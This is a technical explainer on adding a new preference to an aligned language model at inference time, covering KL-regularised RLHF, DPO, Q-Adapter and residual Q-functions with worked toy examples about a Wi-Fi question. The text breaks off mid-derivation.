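# Combining an aligned language model with a preference adapter at inference time

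## Adding a preference to a model whose training reward is unknown

Combining a language model with a preference adapter changes how the model writes without retraining it. A developer has already trained the model, called the aligned model, on human preferences. Someone else trains the adapter, a separate component, on a new preference. To produce each word, a program adds the outputs of the aligned model and the adapter, then draws the word from the result. The two together are called the combined model, which is meant to write replies that satisfy both the old preferences and the new one.

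*Q-Adapter* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need to add a preference with a user who asks how to log into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. A model trained to be helpful replies that the user can ask the neighbour for the password or use an app that hacks Wi-Fi networks. A company that has built a service on this model might want it to be more cautious but just as helpful, keeping the first suggestion and replacing the second with a warning.

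If the company had the reward, meaning the score that the original training was meant to raise, it could add a score for caution and train again on the sum, but it will rarely have the reward. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Some models, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, come with all of these, but most do not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that developers have almost never published their rewards. For Meta's release of Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the models before and after preference training and a safety filter, but no reward model.

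### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of each token's probability given all the text before it.

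The network does not compute probabilities directly. Its raw output is one number per token, the logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

Suppose only three tokens could follow "You can ask your neighbour for the password," in the Wi-Fi reply. If the logits are 2 for "or", 1 for "but" and 0 for "and", softmax gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other small examples below.) The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, because a constant added to all three cancels in the division.

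### From comparisons to a trained model

People find it hard to write a formula for a good reply, but much easier to say which of two replies is better. A preference pair records one such judgement as a prompt, the reply a person preferred and the reply they rejected. The two answers to the Wi-Fi question would make a pair, with the cautious one preferred.

To get from pairs to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every reply *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r(x, y)*, and that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference:

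P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r(x, A)* − *r(x, B)*]))

If two responses have equal scores, the chance that one is preferred to the other is 50%. If one leads by a point, its chance is about 73%, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. So preferences never determine the absolute level of a reward.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual construction, which replaces a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then trains the network so that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. If the network gives the hacking reply 1.0 and the cautious reply 0.5, the formula assigns only a 38% probability to the recorded choice, the cautious reply, and training adjusts the two scores until the cautious reply scores higher.

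Lambert summarizes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and use them to train a reward model. In the last step, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The instruction-following model from before the preference training is the reference model, πref. The Wi-Fi model might write a hundred replies to the same question during the last step, and training would make replies with a warning more likely and the others less likely.

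Left to run freely, that last step goes wrong. A reward model is only a rough guide, and a language model under strong pressure can end up with repeated text, a sudden switch of language or other nonsense that happens to score well. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which developers measure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

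KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) · log [ P(token) / Q(token) ]

It is zero when the two are identical. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the trained model puts 90% on one of them, the divergence is about 0.37. Swap the roles of the two models and it becomes 0.51, so it is not a distance in the strict sense, though people often call it one. The penalty bites hardest where the trained model favours tokens that the reference model found very unlikely. Training now maximises

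expected reward − α · KL(trained model ‖ πref)

and this is KL-regularised reward maximisation. The coefficient α sets the price of drifting. Li, Zhang and colleagues call it the entropy weight, since the KL penalty also contains a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens random.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating replies during training. It scores a reply by how much more probable the model under training makes it than the reference model does. Suppose the model under training makes the cautious reply twice as probable as the reference model does, and the hacking reply half as probable. The gap in score is then α times the logarithm of 4. DPO puts that gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the weights to make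 the recorded preference more likely. With α at 0.1, the formula gives that preference a probability of only 53%, so training can still raise it considerably.

### Policy customisation

The company with the Wi-Fi problem faces what *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) calls policy customisation. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which for a language model are tokens. None of the paper's cases involved language. In one, a simulated car that had learned to drive safely and efficiently on a three-lane highway now also had to keep to the rightmost lane where possible, without losing its ability to overtake.

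Write π1 for the aligned model, r1 for the original reward that its developer trained it on, and r2 for the new reward that expresses the added preference. The task is to find the model that maximises

λ·r1 + r2

given π1 but not r1. The reward weight λ is a positive number, and it fixes how much the original reward counts against the new one. As in ordinary RLHF, the full objective also includes a bonus for randomness. Three possible replies to the Wi-Fi question show what λ does.

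| Reply | r1 (helpful) | r2 (cautious) | Sum with λ = 1 | Sum with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the password, or use a hacking app | 2 | −3 | −1 | −2.8 |
| Ask for the password, and do not hack | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.15 |
| Refuse to answer | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.3 |

At λ = 1, the useful answer with a warning scores highest by a wide margin, but at λ = 0.1, helpfulness has little weight and the flat refusal scores highest.

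One could use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate r1 from the aligned model's behaviour, then treat the estimate as the known reward. Li, Tang and colleagues decided against this because practical methods have to learn the reward and a policy together, which can be hard to do well. They also distinguish their problem, policy customisation, from reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the old policy. The penalty uses the old behaviour as a heuristic to guide training, whereas policy customisation makes it one of two objectives, with its own weight.

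For a real language model, r1 is partly hypothetical. Meta aligned Llama 3 through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies), DPO, and rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several generated replies for further training. No single reward function, published or not, defined this whole process. In such a case, r1 stands for a reward under which the finished model would be optimal. Li, Zhang and colleagues, who extended the idea from control problems to language models, list the assumption of RLHF training among their limitations, and it is hard to check from outside how well that assumption holds for a given model.

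### The obvious answer and its cost

Anyone with the weights can keep training them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists easier customisation among the advantages of open-weight models, and fine-tuning is the most direct way to customise them. The company would gather preference pairs that favour caution, run DPO on them, and end up with a single model that costs no more to run than the old one.

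Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this possible with few trainable parameters. The layers of a language model multiply their inputs by large matrices. LoRA freezes those matrices, adds to each the product of two thin ones, and trains only the thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, LoRA adds a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Li, Zhang and colleagues used this rank on a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters and trained about 3 million.

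The problem is forgetting, which means that a model loses earlier abilities when it is trained on something new. Pairs about caution contain little arithmetic and no French grammar, so training on them does nothing to preserve those abilities as the weights change. LoRA does not solve this by itself, because it leaves the original matrices unchanged but every reply still passes through altered layers when the added matrices are switched on. A KL penalty helps, though Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that it acts only on the training data, and the model can still drift on other inputs. Mixing in some of the original training data would also help, but the developer has not published it.

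The amount of forgetting depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Lambert reviews experiments in which a model lost less of its earlier ability with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. He reports the explanation that reinforcement learning trains on replies the model has just produced, which keeps each change small, whereas fixed examples can pull the model towards text it would never have produced. This is a point in favour of fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning needs a reward model and a lot of computing. A company with a file of preference pairs and a few graphics cards is more likely to use supervised fine-tuning or DPO, both of which normally train on fixed data.

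### Adding scores at each token

The alternative is to leave π1 alone and change only the arithmetic that picks the next token:

**combined model's next-token distribution = softmax( *w* · log π1(token) + adapter's score(token) )**

The logarithm of π1 equals the aligned model's logit up to a constant, which softmax ignores, so a program could add the logits instead and get the same answer. The weight *w* is λ multiplied by α1, the entropy weight from the aligned model's own training. Developers seldom publish α1 either, so Li, Tang and colleagues tune *w* as a single number. Strictly, the whole sum is also divided by α̃, the entropy weight of the combined model, which Li, Zhang and colleagues set to 1. The formula can omit the original reward, r1, because KL-regularised training has a closed-form solution that leaves the necessary information about r1 in the aligned model's probabilities.

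In the earlier example, the aligned model gives "or" 67%, "but" 24% and "and" 9% after "You can ask your neighbour for the password,". If the adapter scores these tokens −1, +1 and 0, and *w* is 1, the addition and softmax give "or" 24% and "but" 67%, and leave "and" at 9%. The reply will then most likely turn towards a warning. Halving *w* reduces the aligned model's influence, so "but" rises to 69% and the other two tokens get 15% each.

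The adapter has to give the word "or" a low score, though the word is harmless in itself, because of where the sentence will probably go next. To score a token, the adapter therefore has to estimate how much of the new reward the rest of the reply will bring in.

In this method, an "adapter" is anything that gives each candidate token a score. (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses the word more narrowly, for added layers that feed images and speech into the language model.) In Q-Adapter, the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues, the adapter is a LoRA module. The program runs the same network once with the module switched on, to get the scores, and once with it switched off, to get π1. An adapter can also be a separate small language model that has learned the new preference and whose log-probabilities are the scores. Or it can be a function that takes the text so far and a candidate token and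 returns a score. The program may call this function for only the few tokens with high probability under π1. A LoRA module runs inside the aligned model, so using one requires that model's weights, whereas a small model or scoring function can work with only the aligned model's token probabilities.

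## How KL-regularised training turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities

The combined model can do without the original reward because the best possible model under a KL penalty has a closed-form solution, meaning an exact formula. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026, so the formula is relevant to many of the models a company might want to customise.

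### The best model under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and consider whole replies *y*. Training the reference model on the original reward means looking for the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(y) · r1(y) − α1 · Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / πref(y) ]

where α1 is the entropy weight (many papers write β for it). The solution is

**π1(y) = πref(y) · exp( r1(y) / α1 ) / Z**

Here Z is the sum of πref(y) · exp(r1(y) / α1) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. If α1 is large, the exponentials are all close to one, and the best model's probabilities stay close to the reference model's.

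*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising models at decoding time, derives this with a Lagrange multiplier. A shorter proof also tells us about the models that miss the optimum. Take the logarithm of the formula and rearrange it:

r1(y) = α1 · log [ π1(y) / πref(y) ] + α1 · log Z

Now substitute the right-hand side for r1 in the objective. The reference model cancels, which leaves

objective = α1 · log Z − α1 · KL(π ‖ π1)

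The term α1 · log Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π1. So π1 is the only optimum, and the objective for any other model is lower by α1 times that model's divergence from π1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this identity to argue that KL-regularised training is better understood as matching a target distribution than as maximising a reward with a penalty.

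Here is the Wi-Fi question again, with rounder scores than before and α1 set to 1.

| Reply | πref | r1 (helpful) | πref · exp(r1) | π1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| Ask for the password, or use a hacking app | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| Ask for the password, and do not hack | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, so the best achievable objective is log 2.793, or about 1.03. The untrained reference model scores 0.70, which is its average reward, because it has no penalty. A model that always gave the most helpful reply would get a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 5, about 1.61, so it would score 0.39, which is worse than not training at all. Without the penalty, this model would be optimal, however well r1 captured what people want.

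### Adding a second reward

Rearranging the solution once more gives

log π1(y) − log πref(y) = r1(y) / α1 − log Z

In the example, the left-hand side is −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973 for the three replies. Adding 1.027 to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Someone who has both models but doesn't know Z can still recover the gaps between the rewards, though not their absolute level. Only the gaps matter when choosing between replies to the same prompt. But Z changes from prompt to prompt, so these scores can't be used to compare replies to different prompts.

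Suppose the company's new reward for caution, r2, is 2 for the refusal, 0 for the hacking reply and 1 for the reply with the warning. If the company knew both rewards, it could train the reference model on r1 + r2. The solution would contain the factor exp(r1 + r2), which equals exp(r1) times exp(r2). But πref · exp(r1) is π1 before the division by Z, so the company can get the same solution without knowing r1 by multiplying π1 by exp(r2) and rescaling.

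| Reply | π1 · exp(r2) | Rescaled | πref · exp(r1 + r2) | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 1.323 | 0.433 | 3.695 | 0.433 |
| Ask for the password, or use a hacking app | 0.292 | 0.096 | 0.815 | 0.096 |
| Ask for the password, and do not hack | 1.438 | 0.471 | 4.017 | 0.471 |

Both routes produce the same model. The probability of the hacking reply drops from 29% to 10%. Refusals become much more common because r2 gives them its highest score and r1 deducts only two points.

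The same algebra applies to a model trained on preferences in several rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one. If every round reached its optimum, the final model is πref times one exponential per round, and "the original reward" is a weighted sum of the rewards from all rounds.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that statisticians call this kind of product logarithmic pooling, which merges several experts' probability estimates by taking their weighted geometric average. A reply that one factor makes very unlikely stays unlikely unless the others strongly favour it. If π1 makes one reply a million times less likely than another, r2 has to favour the unlikely one by almost 14 points to make the two equally likely.

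### The penalty as a Bayesian update

The closed form has the same structure as Bayes' rule. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reference model as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the evidence, and the aligned model as the posterior. If a reward is never positive and α1 is 1, its exponential lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that a reply is acceptable. So if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

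A new preference is then a second piece of evidence. Subtracting 2 from every value of r2 in the example leaves the combined model unchanged, and the exponentials of the new values can be read as the probabilities that a judge passes each kind of reply: 100% for refusals, 14% for hacking replies and 37% for replies with a warning. If we draw replies from π1 and discard those the judge fails, the rest are 43% refusals, 10% hacking replies and 47% replies with a warning. These are the combined model's probabilities, obtained without any training, but about six in ten drafts are discarded.

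Korbak and colleagues use this reading to separate the choice of target distribution from the method of sampling from it, two decisions that reinforcement learning combines. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to bring the model close to the target. Decoding-time methods leave the weights unchanged and alter how the model generates text. The simplest of these is filtering drafts. Adding an adapter's scores at each token is also a decoding-time method, but it steers the reply during generation instead of discarding finished drafts. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which simulates reinforcement learning for black-box agents, includes a proof of the equivalence for a penalty of any size.

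Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view has limits. For example, it offers little help in choosing α1, and it does not explain why the average reward in one set of RLHF experiments rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### From whole replies to single tokens

A program draws tokens, not whole replies, so the identity has to hold one token at a time. Call the text so far *s*, the next token *a*, and the text with that token added *s′*. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the token-level version for a model at its optimum. With a discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards if it is below 1, it reads

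α1 · log [ π1(a|s) / πref(a|s) ] = r1(s, a) + γ · V1(s′) − V1(s)

V1 is the soft value, which measures how much reward can still be expected from a given point onwards. At the start of a reply, with γ = 1, it equals the α1 · log Z from before. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) notes that one can estimate it simply, by drawing replies from the reference model, averaging exp(r1 / α1) over them, taking the logarithm and multiplying by α1. For a half-written reply, the average is over the reference model's possible completions.

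In the example, let the refusal begin with "Sorry" and the other two replies with "Ask". The reference model starts with "Ask" half the time, and then finishes with the hacking app in 60% of those cases and the warning in 40%. The soft value is 1.03 at the start and 1.52 after "Ask", so the log-ratio for "Ask" should be the difference, about 0.50. The aligned model starts with "Ask" 82% of the time, and log(0.82 / 0.5) is indeed about 0.50. The word has no reward of its own, but it leads to replies with high rewards. If the reply finishes with the hacking app, that ending has a log-ratio of 1 − 1.52, or −0.52. Adding the two steps gives the log-ratio of the whole reply, about −0.03.

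The soft values cancel when summed over any reply, because each token adds the value of the text it leads to and the next token subtracts it. Only the starting value remains, and it doesn't depend on which tokens are chosen. Adding such differences in value to a reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues take this result from a 1999 paper on reward shaping by Andrew Ng and others.

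One more step removes the reference model from the left-hand side. The KL penalty consists of a bonus for randomness and an average of α1 · log πref, and the latter can count as part of the reward. With r1 in this wider sense,

**α1 · log π1(a|s) = r1(s, a) + γ · V1(s′) − V1(s)**

The right-hand side is r1 plus terms that do not affect the best policy, so maximising λα1 · log π1 + r2 gives the same policy as maximising λr1 + r2.

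### Ordinary fine-tuning already adds the rewards

Now consider a company that has never heard of policy customisation. It takes the aligned model, trains it on r2, and adds a standard KL penalty for moving away from π1, with weight α̃. Written out, the quantity it maximises at each token is

r2 + α̃ · log π1 + α̃ · (entropy of the new model)

Policy customisation maximises

r2 + λα1 · log π1 + α̃ · (entropy of the new model)

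These are the same when λα1 = α̃. So KL-regularised training that starts from an aligned model already optimises a weighted sum of the old reward and the new one, where the old reward has weight λ = α̃ / α1. If the developer used an α1 of 0.1 and the company picks a penalty of 0.05, the old reward counts half as much as the new one. With a penalty of 0.2, it counts twice as much. The company therefore sets λ when it picks the penalty, even if it doesn't intend to, but it can't calculate λ without α1, which developers usually don't publish.

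Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Residual Policy Gradient* for the case where the two entropy weights are equal and λ is 1. They conclude that the KL penalty not only stops a model from drifting but also trades off two tasks at the level of their rewards. They argue that if human language follows from some implicit reward, and the original language model is roughly optimal for it, then ordinary RLHF maximises the sum of that reward and the one from human preferences.

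They nevertheless recommend setting the weight on log π1 separately from the weight on entropy, because the old policy may not be optimal, its entropy weight may be unknown, and the new policy need not use the same one. They tested this on simulated robots with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A running "cheetah" had to spare one leg joint, a one-legged hopper had to jump higher, and a four-legged "ant" had to move sideways as well as forwards. The table gives the total of the old and new rewards, from the best checkpoints across five training runs.

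| Robot | Old policy, unchanged | KL penalty | Separate weights | Trained with both rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 5,357 | 5,419 | 5,488 | 5,556 |
| Hopper | 5,134 | 3,864 | 4,401 | 5,143 |
| Ant | 4,875 | 4,019 | 5,568 | 6,185 |

The KL penalty fell short of the last column for all three robots, although in theory it should have matched it, because the experiment used equal entropy weights. For two of the robots, it did worse than the unchanged old policy. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the assumption that the starting policy was optimal. That seems right for the ant, where they got their gain by making the weight on log π1 a hundred times larger. But separate weights also made the hopper worse than before customisation, so the training itself may be part of the problem. The comparison also slightly favours separate weights, since they give the experimenter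 an extra number to tune.

### Does Q-Adapter have a different objective?

Li, Zhang and colleagues write that "the only difference" between Q-Adapter's objective and that of KL-regularised training is that Q-Adapter's uses r1 where the other uses log π1. They give this as one reason the KL-regularised methods forgot more in their experiments.

The token-level identity shows that this difference does not affect the optimum, because r1 and log π1 differ, apart from the factor α1, only by soft values that cancel. The proof in Li, Zhang and colleagues' appendix uses the same step, adding λα1 · log π1 to both sides of their update rule to get standard soft Q-learning on the reward r2 + λα1 · log π1. With matching weights, Q-Adapter and KL-regularised training therefore have the same optimal model.

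In practice, the two methods put different weights on log π1. Q-Adapter sets λα1 to 0.01 and α̃ to 1, while KL-regularised training with the same α̃ would use a weight of 1. Q-Adapter's objective therefore ties it to the aligned model a hundred times more weakly, so if it forgets less, something other than the objective must explain why.

One candidate is that the KL penalty acts only on the training data, as Li, Zhang and colleagues point out. Q-Adapter runs the frozen π1 on every prompt, so that part of the sum is always exact. But the adapter's scores also come from limited data and can be just as wrong on an unfamiliar prompt.

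### When the aligned model is not optimal

All of this assumes that π1 is optimal for its reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, since one can treat its logits as a soft Q-function and derive the reward from them. But that reward may be very different from the one the developer intended. For a model trained only by imitation, it amounts to a reward for sounding like the training text, including its mistakes.

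Stopping training early causes a similar problem. Suppose the developer of the Wi-Fi model had stopped when the three probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The recovered rewards would then be −0.22, 0 and 0.41, so the gap between the refusal and the best reply would shrink from 2 points to 0.63. Multiplying by exp(r2) as before gives a combined model that refuses 73% of the time, compared with 43% for the properly trained version. Raising λ would widen the gaps but would not restore their proportions, because the two steps between replies should be equal and here one is nearly twice the other.

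Published evidence suggests that an early-stopped model is not simply the optimum for a stronger KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, at the same KL distance from the starting model, training with an explicit penalty got more of the reward it was optimising than early stopping did, though it did no better on the true goal behind that reward. The derivation requires the model to be the best available for r1 at its KL distance, and the early-stopped models were not.

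Some popular training methods have a different target. GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, draws a group of replies to each prompt and scores each reply by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Dymetman treats GRPO as an instance of the KL-regularised objective. Vojnovic and Yun analyse it more closely and find that its stable solutions multiply πref by something other than an exponential of the reward. In groups of two, for example, the better reply scores +1 and the other −1, regardless of the gap between their rewards. They show that dropping the division by the standard deviation and using the ordinary KL penalty restores the exponential form.

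A network may also be unable to represent its target. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes sequences of three tokens and gets a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens match. The model picks each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the third cannot depend directly on the first. As the KL penalty weakens, the model's output becomes less varied. At a penalty weight of 0.1, it writes 0, 0, 0 in 97% of cases and 0, 2, 0 in under 2%, although both earn full reward. If the starting model gave the two sequences about equal probability, the reward recovered from the trained model would differ between them by roughly 0.4 instead of zero. Dymetman saw a similar collapse under a weak penalty even when the model could represent the target, because gradient descent did not find it.

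Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can take extremely long to reach the optimum. They construct a case with one prompt and a starting model that gives a best reply at least one time in six. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and GRPO descend, then steadily raises the average reward while pushing the best replies' probability close to zero, as other good replies take their place. The best replies can take exponentially many steps to become likely again. A KL penalty against the starting model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal model is also too weak to stop the collapse. If a developer released the model while those replies were still improbable, the recovered reward would give them a strongly negative score.

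Huang and colleagues find that regularly replacing the reference model with the latest version of the trained one avoids the problem. This would keep the product form. If each of *K* rounds reached its own optimum, the final model would be πref · exp(K · r1 / α1), the same as after a single round with an entropy weight *K* times smaller. Outsiders would then find it even harder to work out α1.

These results come from theorems and toy models, so they show how the assumption can fail, but not how badly it fails in a deployed model. Measuring that would require computing the divergence between the released model and the optimum for its reward, and the developer has kept that reward private.

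### The reference model inside the recovered reward

Even a perfectly optimal π1 has one more complication. Under a KL penalty, the r1 in the token-level identity includes α1 · log πref, and πref is where most of the model's fluency comes from: its grammar, its spelling and its sense of which word can follow which. Multiplying r1 by λ multiplies that part too. Written out for whole replies, the combined model is proportional to

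πref^(λα1/α̃) · exp( (λr1 + r2) / α̃ )

where r1 is once more the developer's reward alone. If λα1 equals α̃, the exponent on πref is 1 and fluency keeps its normal weight. This is the case of ordinary KL-regularised training, and in this respect it is the safer choice. Once the two weights come apart, as Wang and colleagues recommend, the exponent moves away from 1.

With λ set to 2 in the Wi-Fi example and both entropy weights left at 1, the combined model gives the refusal a probability of 22%, the hacking reply 8% and the reply with a warning 70%. Doubling only the helpfulness reward would give 10%, 6% and 83%. The difference arises because the reference model gives refusing a high probability, and doubling λ doubles the weight on that tendency as well as on the helpfulness reward.

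Small values of λ are riskier for the quality of the text. Suppose the aligned model makes a sensible word 10,000 times more likely than a garbled one. An exponent of 0.5 reduces that ratio to 100. Q-Adapter's exponent of 0.01 reduces it to about 1.1, so the aligned model does almost nothing to keep the text grammatical and the adapter has to do it instead. Unlike a small scoring function that measures only caution, Q-Adapter's adapter is well suited to this because it is the same large network with a LoRA module switched on.

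A program that also ran the reference model could weight log π1 − log πref and log πref separately, so that λ changed only the alignment. But it would have to run another large model at every token, and it could do so only if the developer had released the reference model.

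## Choosing the next token when the reward depends on the whole reply

The formula for the combined model is exact for whole replies. It multiplies each reply's probability under the aligned model by an exponential of the new reward, then rescales the results. Multiplying two next-token distributions, rescaling and drawing a token at each step generally produces a different distribution over replies, because each rescaling discards information about what can come next.

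### A two-token counterexample

Suppose the adapter is a second language model, and the new reward for a reply is its log-probability under the adapter. With all weights set to 1, the exact combined model multiplies the two models' probabilities for each whole reply and rescales the products to sum to 1.

Suppose a reply has two tokens. The aligned model and the adapter both assign probability 0.5 to each of A and B as the first token. After A, the aligned model assigns 0.9 to x and 0.1 to y, while the adapter assigns 0.1 to x and 0.9 to y. After B, both models assign 0.5 to each of x and y.

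| Reply | Aligned model | Adapter | Product | Exact combination | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.132 | 0.25 |
| A y | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.132 | 0.25 |
| B x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.368 | 0.25 |
| B y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.368 | 0.25 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.17, gives the exact column. The reply starts with A with probability 0.265 under the exact combination, but with probability 0.5 under token-by-token multiplication.

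The difference comes from the second token. After A, the two models' probabilities for x multiply to 0.09, and so do their probabilities for y, for a total of 0.18. After B, the total is 0.5. The exact rule makes A less likely because its total is low. The token-by-token rule computes the total only after choosing A, and then divides by it, so the total has no effect on the choice. The rule therefore does not account for the fact that every continuation of A is unlikely under one of the two models. In the Wi-Fi reply, A might be the opening "Another way is", which the aligned model usually finishes with a hacking app and the adapter with a trip to the library. A good combination would use that opening less often.

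For any reply, the two rules are related by

exact probability = token-by-token probability × (product of the step totals) / Z

where Z is the 0.17 from before. For replies that start with A, the correction is 0.5 × 0.18 / 0.17, or 0.53, and for the others it is 1.47. The local rule is exact only if the product of the step totals is the same for every reply.

Small differences in the step total compound over a long reply. Suppose one opening leads to 50 tokens with a step total of 0.9 each, and another leads to 50 tokens with 0.8 each. If the openings are otherwise equal, the exact rule makes the second opening about 360 times less likely than the first, while the local rule treats them the same.

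Only part of the gap comes from conflict between the models. After B they are identical, yet the total is 0.5, because multiplying a distribution by itself favours predictable text. It also favours short replies, since each extra token usually adds a factor below 1. Taking the square root of every probability removes this effect, because the step total is then 1 wherever the models are identical. The exact probability of A becomes 0.375, while the local rule still gives 0.5.

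In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", generated 200 completions with the token-by-token product, and scored each one with both that product and the whole-reply product. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." compared with the whole-reply product. The word "a" is likely to come next after either prompt, even though "a great guy." is an unlikely answer to the two together.

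As a check, they scored the completions with the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The scores correlated at 0.96 with the whole-reply product but at only 0.09 with the token-by-token product, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The example uses one pair of prompts, chosen to illustrate the point, on an old model, so we can't infer from it how large the error usually is.

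### A published proposition that the example contradicts

In *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) pair a large language model with a small one that acts as the adapter. They define the combined model, which they call a Residual Alignment Model, by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each whole reply and rescaling the results. According to their Proposition 2.1, multiplying and rescaling at each token gives the same distribution.

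The proof in their appendix starts from Z, a sum over all replies of a product with one term per token. They use the distributive property to exchange the sum and the product, turning Z into a product with one sum per token. That property makes (a + b)(c + d) equal to the sum of all four products because c and d are the same whether they multiply a or b. But in a language model the probabilities of the second token depend on the first, so there is no common factor to take out.

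In the counterexample, the left-hand side of the equation is 0.17. On the right-hand side, the sum for the first token is 0.5, and the sum for the second is 0.18 after A and 0.5 after B. This makes the right-hand side 0.09 or 0.25, depending on the first token, which the left-hand side sums over. Neither equals 0.17, so the proposition is false as stated. It holds when the sum at each step is the same whatever tokens came before, but there is no reason to expect this of real language models.

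Liu and colleagues' decoding method can still be useful despite the error, and their experiments measure how well it generates text. But they derived their training loss for the whole-reply product, and their decoder samples from a different distribution.

### The residual Q-function

An adapter can repair the token-by-token rule if its scores account for the rest of the reply. In the counterexample, lowering the score of A by log(0.5 / 0.18), or about 1.02, reduces its probability to 0.265. Li, Tang and colleagues derive the general form of this score, which they call the residual Q-function.

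Their derivation starts with the soft Q-function, the expected future reward of choosing a token now, with a bonus for randomness later. As before, *s* is the text so far, *a* is the next token, *s′* is the text with that token added, and r1 includes the reference model's contribution. The aligned model's soft Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation

Q1(s, a) = r1(s, a) + γ · V1(s′)

with V1(s) = α1 · log Σₐ exp( Q1(s, a) / α1 )

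So the value of a token is its immediate reward plus the soft value of the text it leads to. The soft value is a smoothed maximum over the next choices. An optimal aligned model picks each token with probability exp((Q1 − V1) / α1), and taking logarithms gives

Q1(s, a) = α1 · log π1(a|s) + V1(s)

The combined model has its own soft Q-function, Q̃, for the reward λr1 + r2 and the entropy weight α̃:

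Q̃(s, a) = λ · r1(s, a) + r2(s, a) + γ · Ṽ(s′)

Nobody outside the developer can compute this, because it contains r1. Li, Tang and colleagues therefore define the residual Q-function as the part that remains after subtracting λ times the aligned model's soft Q-function:

Q̂(s, a) = Q̃(s, a) − λ · Q1(s, a)

Substituting the two Bellman equations cancels λr1, which leaves

Q̂(s, a) = r2(s, a) + γ · [ Ṽ(s′) − λ · V1(s′) ]

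The soft values are still unknown. To remove them, rewrite Q̃ at the next step as Q̂ + λQ1, and replace Q1 with the expression in terms of log π1:

Q̃(s′, a′) = Q̂(s′, a′) + λα1 · log π1(a′|s′) + λ · V1(s′)

The last term is the same for every next token *a′*. It therefore comes out of the smoothed maximum unchanged, so Ṽ(s′) contains exactly one λV1(s′), and this cancels the one in the brackets. The result is

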